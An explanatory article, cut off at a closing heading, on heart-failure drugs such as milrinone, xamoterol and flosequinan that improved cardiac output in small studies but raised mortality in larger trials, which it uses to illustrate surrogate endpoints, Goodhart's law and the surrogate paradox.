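# Heart-failure drugs that improved cardiac output and raised mortality, and what they show about optimizing a proxy

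## Why did cardiologists expect a stronger heartbeat to prolong life?

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only while pressure builds up behind it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, drug companies and cardiologists tested several drugs that made failing hearts pump better on the standard measurements. In later trials large enough to compare death rates, patients taking milrinone, xamoterol or flosequinan died more often than those taking a placebo (an inert lookalike).

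Many of that period's drugs were inotropes, which make the heart muscle contract more forcefully. In *The Search for the Ideal Positive Inotropic Agent*, Milton Packer (1993) counted nearly 100 new ones in twenty years and traced them to the belief that weak contraction is the fundamental defect in chronic heart failure. Decades of respectable physiology supported this belief, and much of that physiology is still accepted.

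### The weak pump and its measurements

The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, fills with blood from the lungs and squeezes it out to the rest of the body. In roughly half of heart-failure patients, the ones discussed here, the squeeze is weak. Too little blood reaches their muscles, so they tire. Blood also backs up toward the lungs, making them short of breath, at first on the stairs and eventually in bed. Goldenberg, reviewing the newer inotropes, attributed the symptoms to much the same two problems, a rise in pressure in the lungs' small vessels during exercise and poor blood flow to the working muscles.

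Massie and Conway (1987), in *Survival of patients with congestive heart failure*, reported that only about half of patients survived five years after heart failure began. Among patients with advanced symptoms at referral centers, 40 to 60 percent survived one year. By 1987, drugs could markedly relieve most patients' symptoms, but the prognosis remained poor.

Doctors can measure how a heart is pumping by threading a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart, a technique that came into clinical use in the 1940s. Measurements of blood flow and pressure are called hemodynamic measures. One is the cardiac index, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute divided by the patient's body surface area, so doctors can compare patients of different sizes. It is roughly 2.5 to 4 liters per minute per square meter in a healthy adult at rest. Another is the filling pressure, the pressure in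 the left ventricle just before it contracts. It normally stays below about 12 millimeters of mercury, and a high reading means that blood is backing up.

Ejection fraction is the share of the ventricle's blood that leaves with each beat, and doctors usually measure it with a scan. A ventricle that holds 120 milliliters and expels 72 has an ejection fraction of 60 percent, which is normal; 40 percent or less counts as reduced. Doctors assign a New York Heart Association (NYHA) class by asking what the patient can do. Class I means no symptoms, class II means symptoms on ordinary activity, class III means symptoms on light activity, and class IV means symptoms at rest.

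The new drugs did very well on hemodynamic measures. Milrinone blocks an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside heart cells. Tariq and Aronow (2015) explain in *Use of Inotropic Agents in Treatment of Systolic Heart Failure* that more cyclic AMP lets more calcium into the cell, and calcium drives contraction. In *Evaluation of a New Bipyridine Inotropic Agent*, Baim, McDowell and colleagues (1983) gave the drug intravenously to 20 patients with severe heart failure. Their average cardiac index rose from 1.9, well below the healthy range, to 2.9, within it, and their filling pressure fell from 27 to 18. Two years later, in *Positive inotropic and vasodilator actions of milrinone*, Jaski, Fifer and colleagues raised the dose in steps in 11 patients. The volume of blood pumped with each beat rose with the dose, increasing by half at the highest dose. This dose-response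 relationship is good evidence that the drug caused the improvement.

### From output to survival

The reasoning of the time, set out as an argument, went like this:

1. Among patients with heart failure, those whose hearts pump less blood tend to die sooner.
2. The drug makes the heart pump more blood.
3. Therefore the drug will help patients live longer.

The first two statements can be true and the third false, because the first compares different patients, while the third is about the same patients with and without a drug. Low output may mostly be a sign of how much heart muscle the disease has already destroyed, in which case a drug that drives the surviving muscle harder raises output without restoring the lost muscle. Or the drug may have another, unmeasured effect that kills people. To reach the third statement, one has to assume that raising output with this particular drug is as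 good for a patient as having had a higher output in the first place, and that the drug's other effects do not cancel the gain.

Physicians thought of heart failure as a disorder of flow and pressure, so they designed treatments to correct flow and pressure, Packer observed in *The neurohormonal hypothesis* (1992). Few people spelled out the assumption that a stronger heartbeat would prolong life, partly because so much seemed to support it. Katz, a cardiologist active since the 1950s, recalls in *The “Modern” View of Heart Failure* that researchers had shown convincingly by the late 1960s that failing hearts contract weakly. Biochemists had meanwhile worked out how calcium governs contraction, which gave chemists a target for new drugs. Digitalis, already in use, seemed to work by strengthening the heartbeat, and drugs that raise cyclic AMP improved blood flow in the short term. *Effect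 of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (1991), which reported milrinone's effect on deaths, opens by noting that doctors had viewed such drugs as "a particularly rational approach."

Some researchers doubted that a stronger heartbeat would prolong life. *New positive inotropic drugs for the treatment of congestive heart failure* (1985) granted that improved blood flow might make patients with severe disease feel better, but warned that survival might not change, because it seemed to depend on the amount of muscle damage and its progression, and inotropes affected neither. Katz describes a more radical objection from researchers who thought failing hearts were short of energy. They argued that a drug that makes these hearts work harder could do harm, and that beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's energy use, might help. Physiology alone could not settle the sharp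 controversy that followed.

### Why measure output and not deaths?

Cardiac index served in these studies as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for stroke. In *Role of Surrogate End-Points in the Evaluation of Drugs for Heart-Failure*, Lipicky and Packer (1993) noted that researchers usually choose a surrogate because it has a known statistical association with the outcome and because they believe the disease process links the two. Researchers can check the association in records of past patients, but Lipicky and Packer thought that errors usually came from the belief about the disease process. They concluded that a drug's effect on a surrogate provides a hypothesis about clinical benefit but no data on it.

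Judging a drug by a surrogate can be reasonable, since many drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes. But heart failure has no surrogate with a comparable record. The US FDA's *Treatment for Heart Failure* (2019), a draft guidance for drug makers, still listed no validated surrogate for clinical benefit in the disease.

A surrogate endpoint is one kind of proxy, a measure that people optimize or judge by in place of their real goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. For example, higher cardiac output may go with a healthier heart among untreated patients. But once chemists start choosing compounds because they raise output, they will also select some that raise it in ways that don't benefit the heart.

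Cardiac index was an attractive surrogate because it allowed small, short trials. It changes within hours of a dose, and investigators can measure each patient before and after, so 20 patients can be enough. Deaths are less frequent and take longer to observe. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients die within a year on placebo and a drug would reduce that to 24, which would be a fine result. A trial with 20 patients in each group could expect about six deaths on placebo and five on the drug, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, investigators would need to follow about 850 patients in each group for a year. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, call the resources such trials require a powerful incentive to look for designs with fewer patients,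 shorter follow-up and lower cost.

In trials that count deaths, all-cause mortality means death from any cause, so a patient who dies of pneumonia or in a car crash counts the same as one whose heart stops. Investigators don't have to judge why someone died, and the count includes deaths the drug causes in ways nobody was watching for. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. If 2 in 100 patients die each month on the drug and 1 in 100 on placebo, the hazard ratio for death is 2. Any ratio above 1 means a higher death rate with treatment.

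A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95 percent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. A hazard ratio of 1.3 with an interval from 0.9 to 1.9, for instance, suggests harm but is also consistent with no effect or a slight benefit.

### Early warnings

The first warning came from amrinone, the compound from which chemists derived milrinone. In *Hemodynamic and clinical limitations of long-term inotropic therapy with amrinone*, Packer, Medina and Yushak (1984) describe giving it by mouth to 31 patients with severe chronic heart failure. The patients' hearts pumped markedly more blood with each beat in the first 48 hours. This gain had disappeared after two to ten weeks, and when the doctors stopped the drug, the volume per beat fell below its starting level. Only three patients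 improved clinically. Ten died in the first two weeks, and 16 were dead within three months.

Those numbers are terrible, but the study had no control group of similar patients who went without the drug over the same months. It could show that the early gain in pumping did not last and that many patients died, but not how many would have died anyway. Packer and his coauthors pointed out that the death rate was twice that in comparable trials of vasodilators (drugs that widen blood vessels), but the patients in those trials may have been less ill to begin with. The lack of a control group also weakens their inference that the drug made the disease advance, since severe heart failure advances without it too. With only 31 patients, the death rate is also imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval around 16 deaths runs from about 35 to 68 percent. Even the lower figure is high for three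 months, given that 40 to 60 percent of advanced patients at Massie and Conway's referral centers died over a whole year. The series was therefore a real reason for alarm, though it did not prove that the drug was harmful.

Baim and colleagues had gone on to treat 19 of their 20 milrinone patients by mouth, for six months on average. Four died, but the survivors' symptoms improved, and the team concluded that the drug "shows promise" for long-term treatment. Without a control group, four deaths among patients this sick could not show whether milrinone prolonged life, shortened it or had no effect on survival.

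*Long-term oral administration of amrinone for congestive heart failure* (1985) reported a controlled trial that randomly assigned 99 patients to amrinone or placebo for 12 weeks. The earlier series had lacked random assignment, which makes the two groups alike apart from chance. Exercise tolerance improved by 37 percent on the drug and 35 percent on placebo, which shows how much patients in a study can improve without help from the drug. Symptoms, ejection fraction, and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to reveal much about deaths. With about 50 patients in each group, even ten deaths against five would not have been statistically significant.

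The other warning came from a related area of cardiology and, unlike the first, was backed by data from a controlled trial. People who survive a heart attack often have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. When skeptics proposed a trial against placebo, many colleagues thought it would be unethical to withhold drugs that so obviously worked, as Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and official at the US National Institutes of Health, recalled in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

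The trial the skeptics wanted was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Its design favored the surrogate, because the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. That comes to about one extra death for every 22 patients who took the drugs, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

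Only counting deaths would have revealed the problem. The fuller account, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reported no difference between the groups in nonlethal events such as fainting, angina or repeat heart attacks. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo, and the investigators could not explain why.

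CAST, a randomized trial, had now shown that the argument for heart-rhythm drugs failed, and the argument for inotropes had the same form. However, CAST did not test inotropes or enroll patients because they had heart failure, so a cardiologist who believed in milrinone could fairly answer that suppressing stray beats is different from strengthening a weak heart.

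## What did the trials of milrinone, xamoterol and flosequinan find?

When the first CAST results appeared in 1989, investigators in the United States and Canada were already enrolling heart-failure patients in a trial that would measure mortality on milrinone. Within a few years, trials had also measured mortality on xamoterol and flosequinan.

For all three drugs, doctors measured blood flow in small groups over hours or weeks, and counted deaths mostly in separate, larger groups whose blood flow they usually did not track. The results can show that a drug improved pumping in some patients and raised the death rate in similar patients, but not whether the patients whose hearts responded best were the ones who died.

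### Milrinone

Milrinone had the most thorough hemodynamic evidence. Baim's team had studied 20 patients. In *Efficacy and safety of sustained (48 hour) intravenous infusions of milrinone*, Anderson, Baim and colleagues (1987) gave the drug to 189 patients, all with class III or IV heart failure. They counted a patient as responding if the cardiac index rose, or the wedge pressure (an estimate of the filling pressure) fell, by at least 20 percent. In the first three hours, 99 percent of patients responded. Among those who stayed on the most common dose, cardiac index was still more than a third above its starting level on the second day.

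Longer studies gave more mixed results. DiBianco, Shabetai and colleagues (1989), in *A Comparison of Oral Milrinone, Digoxin, and Their Combination in the Treatment*, randomly assigned 230 patients to milrinone, digoxin (a form of digitalis that was already available), both drugs or placebo for 12 weeks. Milrinone added 82 seconds to patients' treadmill time compared with placebo. Heart failure worsened in 34 percent of patients on milrinone, compared with 47 percent on placebo and 15 percent on digoxin. A fifth of the milrinone patients deteriorated within two weeks of starting, compared with 3 percent on digoxin. Dangerous heart rhythms became more frequent in 18 percent of patients taking milrinone and 4 percent of those not taking it.

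Resting ejection fraction did not change on milrinone. Baim and colleagues had earlier measured a 27 percent rise after a dose, but only in ten patients who had taken the drug for at least six months. This excluded patients who had died or stopped taking it before then.

Mortality in the 12-week trial was also higher with milrinone. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But the milrinone patients happened to start with lower ejection fractions, and most of the evidence of harm disappeared after DiBianco and colleagues adjusted for this.

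PROMISE, the trial that could settle the matter, began in January 1989 at 119 medical centers. Its investigators enrolled 1,088 patients with class III or IV heart failure and gave them either 40 milligrams of oral milrinone a day or placebo. All of them also took the standard drugs of the time: digoxin, diuretics (which rid the body of excess fluid) and ACE inhibitors (which block the production of a hormone that narrows blood vessels). The investigators stopped the trial in October 1990, five months early, because too many patients were dying on milrinone. The American College of Cardiology's *The Effects of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart failure* (2010) reports 168 deaths on milrinone, or 30 percent, and 127 on placebo, or 24 percent. That is about one extra death for every 17 patients given milrinone, over a median follow-up of only 6.1 months.

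*Effect of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* reports that milrinone raised all-cause mortality by 28 percent in relative terms, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 61 percent. The lower end of that interval is barely above no effect. Investigators who stop a trial because the results look bad are likely to do so when the difference is near its largest, so 28 percent may be an overestimate. On its own, PROMISE is rather weak evidence that milrinone kills, but it is much stronger evidence that milrinone does not prolong life, because the interval excludes even a small benefit.

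The other results strengthen the evidence that milrinone did harm. Mortality rose by 53 percent (confidence interval 13 to 107 percent) in class IV patients, who had the most to gain from a stronger heartbeat. No subgroup lived longer on the drug. More milrinone patients were hospitalized (44 percent against 39), and more had fainting spells and low blood pressure. The drug did not improve symptoms or the ability to carry out daily activities, so the larger trial found no benefit to match the 82 seconds on the treadmill. *Effect of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* reports that milrinone had improved both heart function and survival in animal experiments, which the trial's results contradicted.

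### Was the dose too high?

One could object that the dose of milrinone in PROMISE was too high. Its patients took 40 milligrams a day by mouth, while Baim's had averaged 29, and a smaller or more carefully controlled dose might have kept the benefit without raising mortality.

In OPTIME-CHF, a trial at 78 American hospitals, investigators gave 951 patients admitted for worsening heart failure a 48-hour infusion of milrinone or a saline placebo. The starting rate was the same one that had kept the cardiac index of Anderson's patients more than a third above their baseline. *Short-term intravenous milrinone for acute exacerbation of chronic heart failure* reported no significant difference in the days patients spent in hospital for heart trouble over the next 60 days, with a median of six on milrinone and seven on placebo. Blood pressure fell low enough to need treatment in 10.7 percent of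 milrinone patients and 3.2 percent of placebo patients. New rhythm disturbances in the heart's upper chambers were about three times as common on milrinone. By day 60, 10.3 percent had died on milrinone and 8.9 percent on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A standard infusion, at a rate known to raise output, therefore did patients no measurable good. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because nobody in OPTIME-CHF took a low oral dose for months. The trial also excluded patients whose doctors thought they needed an inotrope, the people the drug was most likely to help.

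Doctors still use milrinone for such patients. *Home Inotropes in Advanced Heart Failure* (Manca, Matassini and colleagues, 2025) describes continuous infusions at home for two groups. Some patients are waiting for a heart transplant or an implanted pump, and the infusion is meant to keep their organs working until then. Others can have neither, and their treatment is palliative, meaning it aims to relieve symptoms, not to lengthen life (*Patient Attributes Associated With Better Long-Term Outcomes on Palliative Milrinone*). American guidelines only weakly recommend long-term home infusion, and European guidelines make no recommendation about it.

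The figures for home infusion come mostly from uncontrolled groups. In one group of 197 patients, most of them on milrinone, blood flow and symptoms improved, and about half of those on palliative treatment were alive after a year. As with the early amrinone deaths, there was no comparison group, so the rate can't show whether treatment lengthened or shortened lives. Manca and colleagues also point out that patients in PROMISE took very different background drugs from today's. For instance, the trial excluded anyone on beta-blockers, which are now standard. The 28 percent figure from PROMISE may therefore not apply to a patient on a home infusion now, but no trial of comparable size has produced a better one.

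### Xamoterol

Xamoterol acts on the beta receptors through which adrenaline and related hormones speed and strengthen the heartbeat. It is a partial agonist, meaning that it stimulates these receptors more weakly than the hormones do. The drug adds stimulation when hormone levels are low, but when they are high it occupies receptors the hormones would otherwise have used, which reduces their effect on the heart. This made it attractive in theory, because it could support the heart at rest and protect it under stress.

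The surrogate evidence came from very small groups. *The efficacy and safety of chronic oral administration of xamoterol to patients* (Pouleur, Hanet and Rousseau, 1989) describes nine people with severe heart failure who were already taking ACE inhibitors and took xamoterol for two months. Their average filling pressure fell from 28 mmHg, more than twice the healthy limit, to 13 mmHg. Ejection fraction rose from 33 to 38 percent, exercise tolerance improved, and nobody had adverse effects. In nine other patients, intravenous xamoterol did not improve the heart's pumping, and in one of them pumping got markedly worse.

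In 1990 a much larger trial reported on 516 patients with class III or IV heart failure, most of whom took the same dose as Pouleur's nine patients, 200 milligrams twice a day. The investigators tested whether xamoterol helped patients exercise for longer, and it did not. Patients on xamoterol reported less breathlessness, but their clinical signs of heart failure were no better than on placebo. Within 100 days, 32 patients (9.1 percent) had died on xamoterol and 6 (3.7 percent) on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Xamoterol in Severe Heart Failure*.

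Those percentages make the risk of death about two and a half times as high on the drug, compared with a 28 percent increase on milrinone, but the estimate is based on only 38 deaths. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent interval from about 1.1 to 5.8 times the placebo risk, and one more death in the placebo group would have widened it to include no effect. The investigators also had not designed the trial to measure mortality, and differences in outcomes a trial was not designed to test deserve extra suspicion. "Two and a half times" is therefore too uncertain to quote as the size of the harm. The exact size hardly mattered to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe, though, because the drug had failed to produce the benefit the trial was testing for and a higher proportion of patients had died on it than on placebo.

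### Flosequinan

Flosequinan, sold as Manoplax by the British company Boots, was mainly a vasodilator. It reduced the resistance the heart had to pump against and, at least in large doses, also acted as an inotrope. In small studies it improved blood flow. Patients also felt better on it, unlike those who took oral milrinone in PROMISE.

In September 1989 Boots considered ending its clinical program for flosequinan because patients on placebo had improved unexpectedly well in exercise tests, but it decided to continue after reanalyzing the data a month later. *Boots Manoplax NDA for Congestive Heart Failure Filed*, an article in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, described the 12-week trial of 193 patients that helped the company's case in 1990. Well-being improved in 56 percent of patients on flosequinan and 34 percent on placebo, and treadmill time typically rose by 96 seconds on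 the drug and 44.5 seconds on placebo. Seven patients on the drug died, and two on placebo.

Nine deaths were too few to prove anything, but a pooled analysis of the flosequinan trials pointed the same way, with a risk of death 1.46 times as high on the drug. A committee advising the FDA, the American drug regulator, considered that analysis in October 1991. Pink Sheet's *Boots Manoplax Increased Mortality to Be Subject of FDA Cmte. Meeting* later reported that the committee refused to recommend the drug for heart failure in general but supported approval for patients who could not tolerate ACE inhibitors. Some members voted against any approval because they wanted to wait for PROFILE, a trial large enough to measure the effect on deaths.

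The FDA did not wait, and on December 30, 1992, it approved flosequinan both for patients who could not tolerate other drugs and for those who still had symptoms on an ACE inhibitor. The label included the pooled mortality figure. By that November the agency had results from another encouraging exercise trial, in 322 patients already taking ACE inhibitors. After 16 weeks, exercise time had risen by 64 seconds on 100 milligrams of flosequinan a day and by 5 seconds on placebo, and quality of life had also improved, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Flosequinan*. Pink Sheet's *Boots Manoplax Addition to Triple CHF Therapy Improves Exercise Tolerance* reported that deaths were spread about evenly across the groups. However, a four-month trial of mostly class II and III patients was unlikely to reveal a difference in mortality.

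American sales began in late March 1993. On April 23 Boots wrote to doctors telling them to stop using the 100 milligram dose, the recommended dose for patients on no other therapy. An interim analysis of PROFILE had estimated the risk of death at that dose to be 1.51 times the risk on placebo. Boots noted in the letter that this was close to the figure already on the label. The pooled analysis had given a similar estimate 18 months earlier, from far less data.

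Boots blamed the dose, as milrinone's defenders could. It had seen no excess of deaths at 75 milligrams and kept the lower strengths on sale. The company had strong reasons to hope they were safe, since its drug division had nothing else significant in development (Wilkinson, 1993, *Study shows risk in Boots' heart drug*). Less than three months later, in July, Boots withdrew the drug altogether after further data showed more hospital admissions at 75 milligrams. In *Boots withdraws heart drug less than a year after launch*, Hunt (1993) asked how many patients had died because of the drug, and a company spokesman replied that nobody could know, "because you are talking about people who are very close to death anyway." He was right that nobody could tell whether the drug had killed a particular patient, which is why a drug can kill many people with severe heart failure without any one doctor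 noticing.

The full PROFILE results were not published until 2017. The investigators randomly assigned 2,354 patients in class III or IV to flosequinan or placebo. Over an average of ten months, 255 patients died on flosequinan and 192 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.39 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 1.67). This is the firmest evidence of harm for any of the three drugs, because the whole interval is well above 1. If the two groups were about equal in size, there was roughly one extra death for every 19 patients given flosequinan.

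### A failed proxy, or a trade of time for comfort?

During their first month in PROFILE, patients on flosequinan were more likely than those on placebo to report feeling better, and less likely to have worsening heart failure. When the trial ended and everyone stopped the tablets, patients coming off flosequinan were more likely to get worse over the following month than those coming off placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug had relieved symptoms in both the short and the long term but raised the risk of death.

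On this reading, the early trials were right that patients could walk further and felt better. The mistake was to infer that they would also live longer. Some people with severe heart failure, breathless in bed and unlikely to survive long anyway, might reasonably accept a shorter expected life in exchange for easier months. In June 1993, Raymond Lipicky of the FDA said a boxed warning would reserve flosequinan for patients "willing to accept the risk of death," according to Pink Sheet's *Boots Manoplax (Flosequinan) Black Box Warning*. Lipicky also wrote with Packer on surrogate endpoints that year.

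However, the case for a trade is weaker than it first looks. Patients may have deteriorated after stopping flosequinan because it had been helping them until then, or because their bodies had adapted to it, so that stopping left them worse off than if they had never started. Patients taken off amrinone had shown something like the second pattern. Flosequinan also increased the risk that the disease would progress, and it isn't clear that patients who spend more time in hospital are more comfortable.

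Patients can make an informed choice to accept a higher risk of death in exchange for feeling better only if the risk is known, and for flosequinan only a trial that counted deaths could establish it with any confidence. Flosequinan's effect on exercise and well-being failed as a proxy for survival, but it was at least partly a real benefit that an informed patient might have wanted. In PROMISE, patients on oral milrinone died more often and got no relief. Today's palliative infusions are a better candidate for such a trade, because doctors offer them openly for comfort, though the evidence on both the comfort and the risk is poor.

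### Ibopamine and vesnarinone

Ibopamine appeared to be a safer choice. It widened blood vessels, seemed to lower the stress hormones that run high in heart failure, and was not thought to be an inotrope. Doctors in several European countries were already prescribing it, and earlier studies, mostly short and in milder patients, had reported better symptoms and exercise tolerance. Hampton, van Veldhuisen and colleagues set out to show that it was safe in severe disease with the PRIME II trial, reported in *Randomised study of effect of ibopamine on survival* (1997). The trial aimed to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.2 or more.

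The safety committee stopped PRIME II in August 1995, after 232 of 953 patients on ibopamine and 193 of 953 on placebo had died. The risk of death was 1.26 times as high on the drug (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.53). Symptoms and quality of life did not differ between the groups. Survival was similar for the first three months and differed only after that, so a 12-week trial like those that had made milrinone and flosequinan look promising would have missed the harm. As in PROMISE, the excess deaths were concentrated in the sickest patients, but Hampton and colleagues chose their subgroups after seeing the deaths and advised caution about them. They could not explain the result, but concluded from it and the earlier trials that a new heart-failure drug has to improve symptoms and must at least not shorten life.

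A randomized trial of vesnarinone, another inotrope, gave a misleading result even though it counted deaths. In *Effects of vesnarinone on morbidity and mortality in patients with heart failure*, Feldman, Bristow and colleagues (1993) first compared two doses with placebo, but they had to stop assigning patients to the higher dose, 120 milligrams a day, because of early deaths. Patients on 60 milligrams a day had a 62 percent lower risk of dying within six months than those on placebo (confidence interval 28 to 80 percent), and their quality of life improved. An inotrope therefore seemed to prolong life at the right dose.

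A letter to the journal, *Vesnarinone for heart failure* (1994), argued that investigators had initially had good reason to expect more benefit from the higher dose, and that the 87 high-dose patients should be counted together with the 239 on the lower dose. The objection was sound, because judging a drug only by the dose that did better makes it easier for a lucky result to pass as a real effect. A 62 percent reduction was also suspiciously large for a drug added to standard treatment, and it rested on fewer than 500 patients.

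The second trial, VEST, was about eight times as large, with 3,833 patients taking 60 milligrams, 30 milligrams or placebo. Its investigators reported in 1998 that 22.9 percent had died on 60 milligrams, the dose that had looked good earlier, compared with 21.0 percent on 30 milligrams and 18.9 percent on placebo. Halving the dose seemed to reduce the excess deaths without clearly eliminating them. Over the first 16 weeks, patients on 60 milligrams had reported a better quality of life than those on placebo.

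## Why did better pumping go with more deaths?

Nobody has established how these drugs killed patients. *Effect of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart Failure*, the report of the PROMISE trial, says the mechanism was unknown. Cardiologists have plausible explanations based on what the drugs do inside heart cells, and trials of other heart drugs partly test these explanations.

### Calcium, energy and heart rate

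Calcium enters a heart cell at the start of each beat and allows two proteins, actin and myosin, to pull against each other, which contracts the cell. The cell then pumps the calcium away and relaxes. Milrinone lets in more calcium by blocking the enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP. The cyclic AMP builds up and activates another enzyme, protein kinase A, which causes the extra calcium to enter (Tariq and Aronow).

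The stress hormone adrenaline also raises cyclic AMP, through the same beta receptors that xamoterol stimulates. Milrinone therefore acts on a heart cell much as adrenaline does.

The extra calcium could kill a patient by disturbing the heart's rhythm. Heart cells keep calcium in an internal store, and an overfilled store can leak between beats and set off an extra beat. In a scarred, stretched heart, a badly timed beat can start a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood. The cell also uses energy to pump calcium away after every beat, so extra calcium raises the heart's demand for oxygen. Many heart-failure patients have narrowed coronary arteries that cannot deliver much more oxygen, so making the heart work harder may damage the remaining muscle.

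The evidence is better for rhythm disturbances than for an energy shortage. DiBianco's team saw dangerous rhythms become more frequent on milrinone, and Tariq and Aronow cite a pooled analysis of 21 randomized trials in which milrinone's class of drugs raised both mortality and rhythm disturbances. In PROMISE, deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease rose by 34 percent (confidence interval 6 to 69 percent), which fits either explanation. The best evidence for an energy shortage comes from a later reanalysis of OPTIME-CHF, in which milrinone was associated with more deaths and readmissions only in patients whose heart failure came from coronary disease. An oxygen shortage would produce this pattern, but researchers made the comparison after the trial was over, and such comparisons often turn up patterns by chance.

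Flosequinan made the heart beat faster. *Importance of assessing changes in ventricular response* reports increases of 6 to 11 beats a minute on 100 milligrams a day. The drug may have acted on the heart directly, perhaps by blocking the same kind of enzyme that milrinone blocks. Or the body may have released stress hormones because its blood vessels had widened. These hormones keep up blood pressure for a while, but they add to a failing heart's work. The PROFILE investigators were worried about fast heart rates, so they put patients through a run-in period meant to reduce the risk. Heart rate and stress hormones rose on flosequinan anyway, and the disease progressed more often.

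A faster heart rate also raises cardiac index. If a heart speeds up from 80 to 90 beats a minute and pumps the same volume with each beat, cardiac index rises by an eighth. In one small trial, flosequinan raised cardiac index by 0.5 and heart rate by 10 beats a minute. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a faster heart rate that was doing harm.

Investigators measured the rhythm disturbances, heart rates and hormones, but only inferred that these changes killed people. To show it, they would have had to prevent one of the changes in a random half of the patients taking the drug and see whether fewer of that half died, which the trials did not do.

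### How can a surrogate improve while more patients die?

The biology may be uncertain, but statisticians can describe the general form of the failure. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead. Applied to cardiac output, they are:

- Low output does not cause death and merely accompanies something that does, such as lost heart muscle.
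- Low output is one cause of death among several, and the drug leaves the others alone.
- The drug helps patients in a way that does not show up in output, so the surrogate misses a benefit.
- The drug has effects of its own, unrelated to output, and these can be harmful.

If low cardiac output is only a marker, or only one of several causes of death, a drug that raises it may be useless. A drug that increases deaths usually does some harm of its own.

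Suppose, as an invented example, that 24 percent of untreated patients die within a year and that their average cardiac index is 2.0. A drug raises every patient's index by 0.5. Each extra unit lowers mortality by 4 percentage points, so the higher output saves 2 patients in 100. But the drug also causes fatal rhythm disturbances, which add 8 points regardless of output. Mortality rises to 24 − 2 + 8, or 30 percent.

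| Cardiac index | One-year mortality, untreated | One-year mortality, on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 24% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 30% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 28% |

In both groups, patients with higher output are less likely to die. A doctor who saw only treated patients would notice that those with the highest output survived most often, and might conclude that the drug was working and even raise the dose. If doubling the dose doubled both effects, output would rise by one unit and mortality would reach 36 percent.

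No amount of data on untreated patients can reveal the problem. Records of a million untreated patients would show precisely that each unit of cardiac index goes with 4 points less mortality, and a small trial would show that the drug adds 0.5 units. Both findings would be correct, but together they would predict a mortality of 22 percent, which leaves out the 8 points caused by the drug itself. Those 8 points don't appear in the records of people who never took the drug or in a trial that measures only output. A safe drug with the same effect on output would produce the same data until someone counted deaths among the people taking it.

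Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates: among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome should not depend on whether they had the treatment. Cardiac index fails this criterion for the invented drug, since at an index of 2.5 mortality is 22 percent without the drug and 30 percent with it. But checking the criterion requires data on deaths among treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may also fail it for another drug with a different side effect.

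The paradox can occur even when the drug has no separate harmful effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example about drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Among 30 percent of the patients, 98 percent survive with suppression and none survive without it. In this group the drug lowers the share with suppression from 98 to 79 percent. In everyone else it raises that share from 2 to 99 percent, but their survival hardly depends on suppression. Averaged over all patients, the drug greatly increases suppression, and suppression greatly improves survival. Survival on the drug still falls by about 5 percentage points, because suppression becomes less common in the patients who need it and more common in those who barely benefit.

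Milrinone probably did not do harm in quite this way, because pumping improved by at least one measure in 99 percent of Anderson's patients. But making the heart work harder might have hurt some of them, if their coronary arteries could not supply the extra oxygen it needed. In that case, a drug with fewer side effects would not solve the problem, because the harm would come from the stronger heartbeat.

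Trial data can't identify such patients directly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug over the same months. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a surrogate on the worst case that the data allow. If the surrogate could indicate the wrong direction of effect for many individuals, its score shrinks toward zero. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires a randomized trial that recorded both the surrogate and the real outcome.

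### Do other heart drugs fit the explanation?

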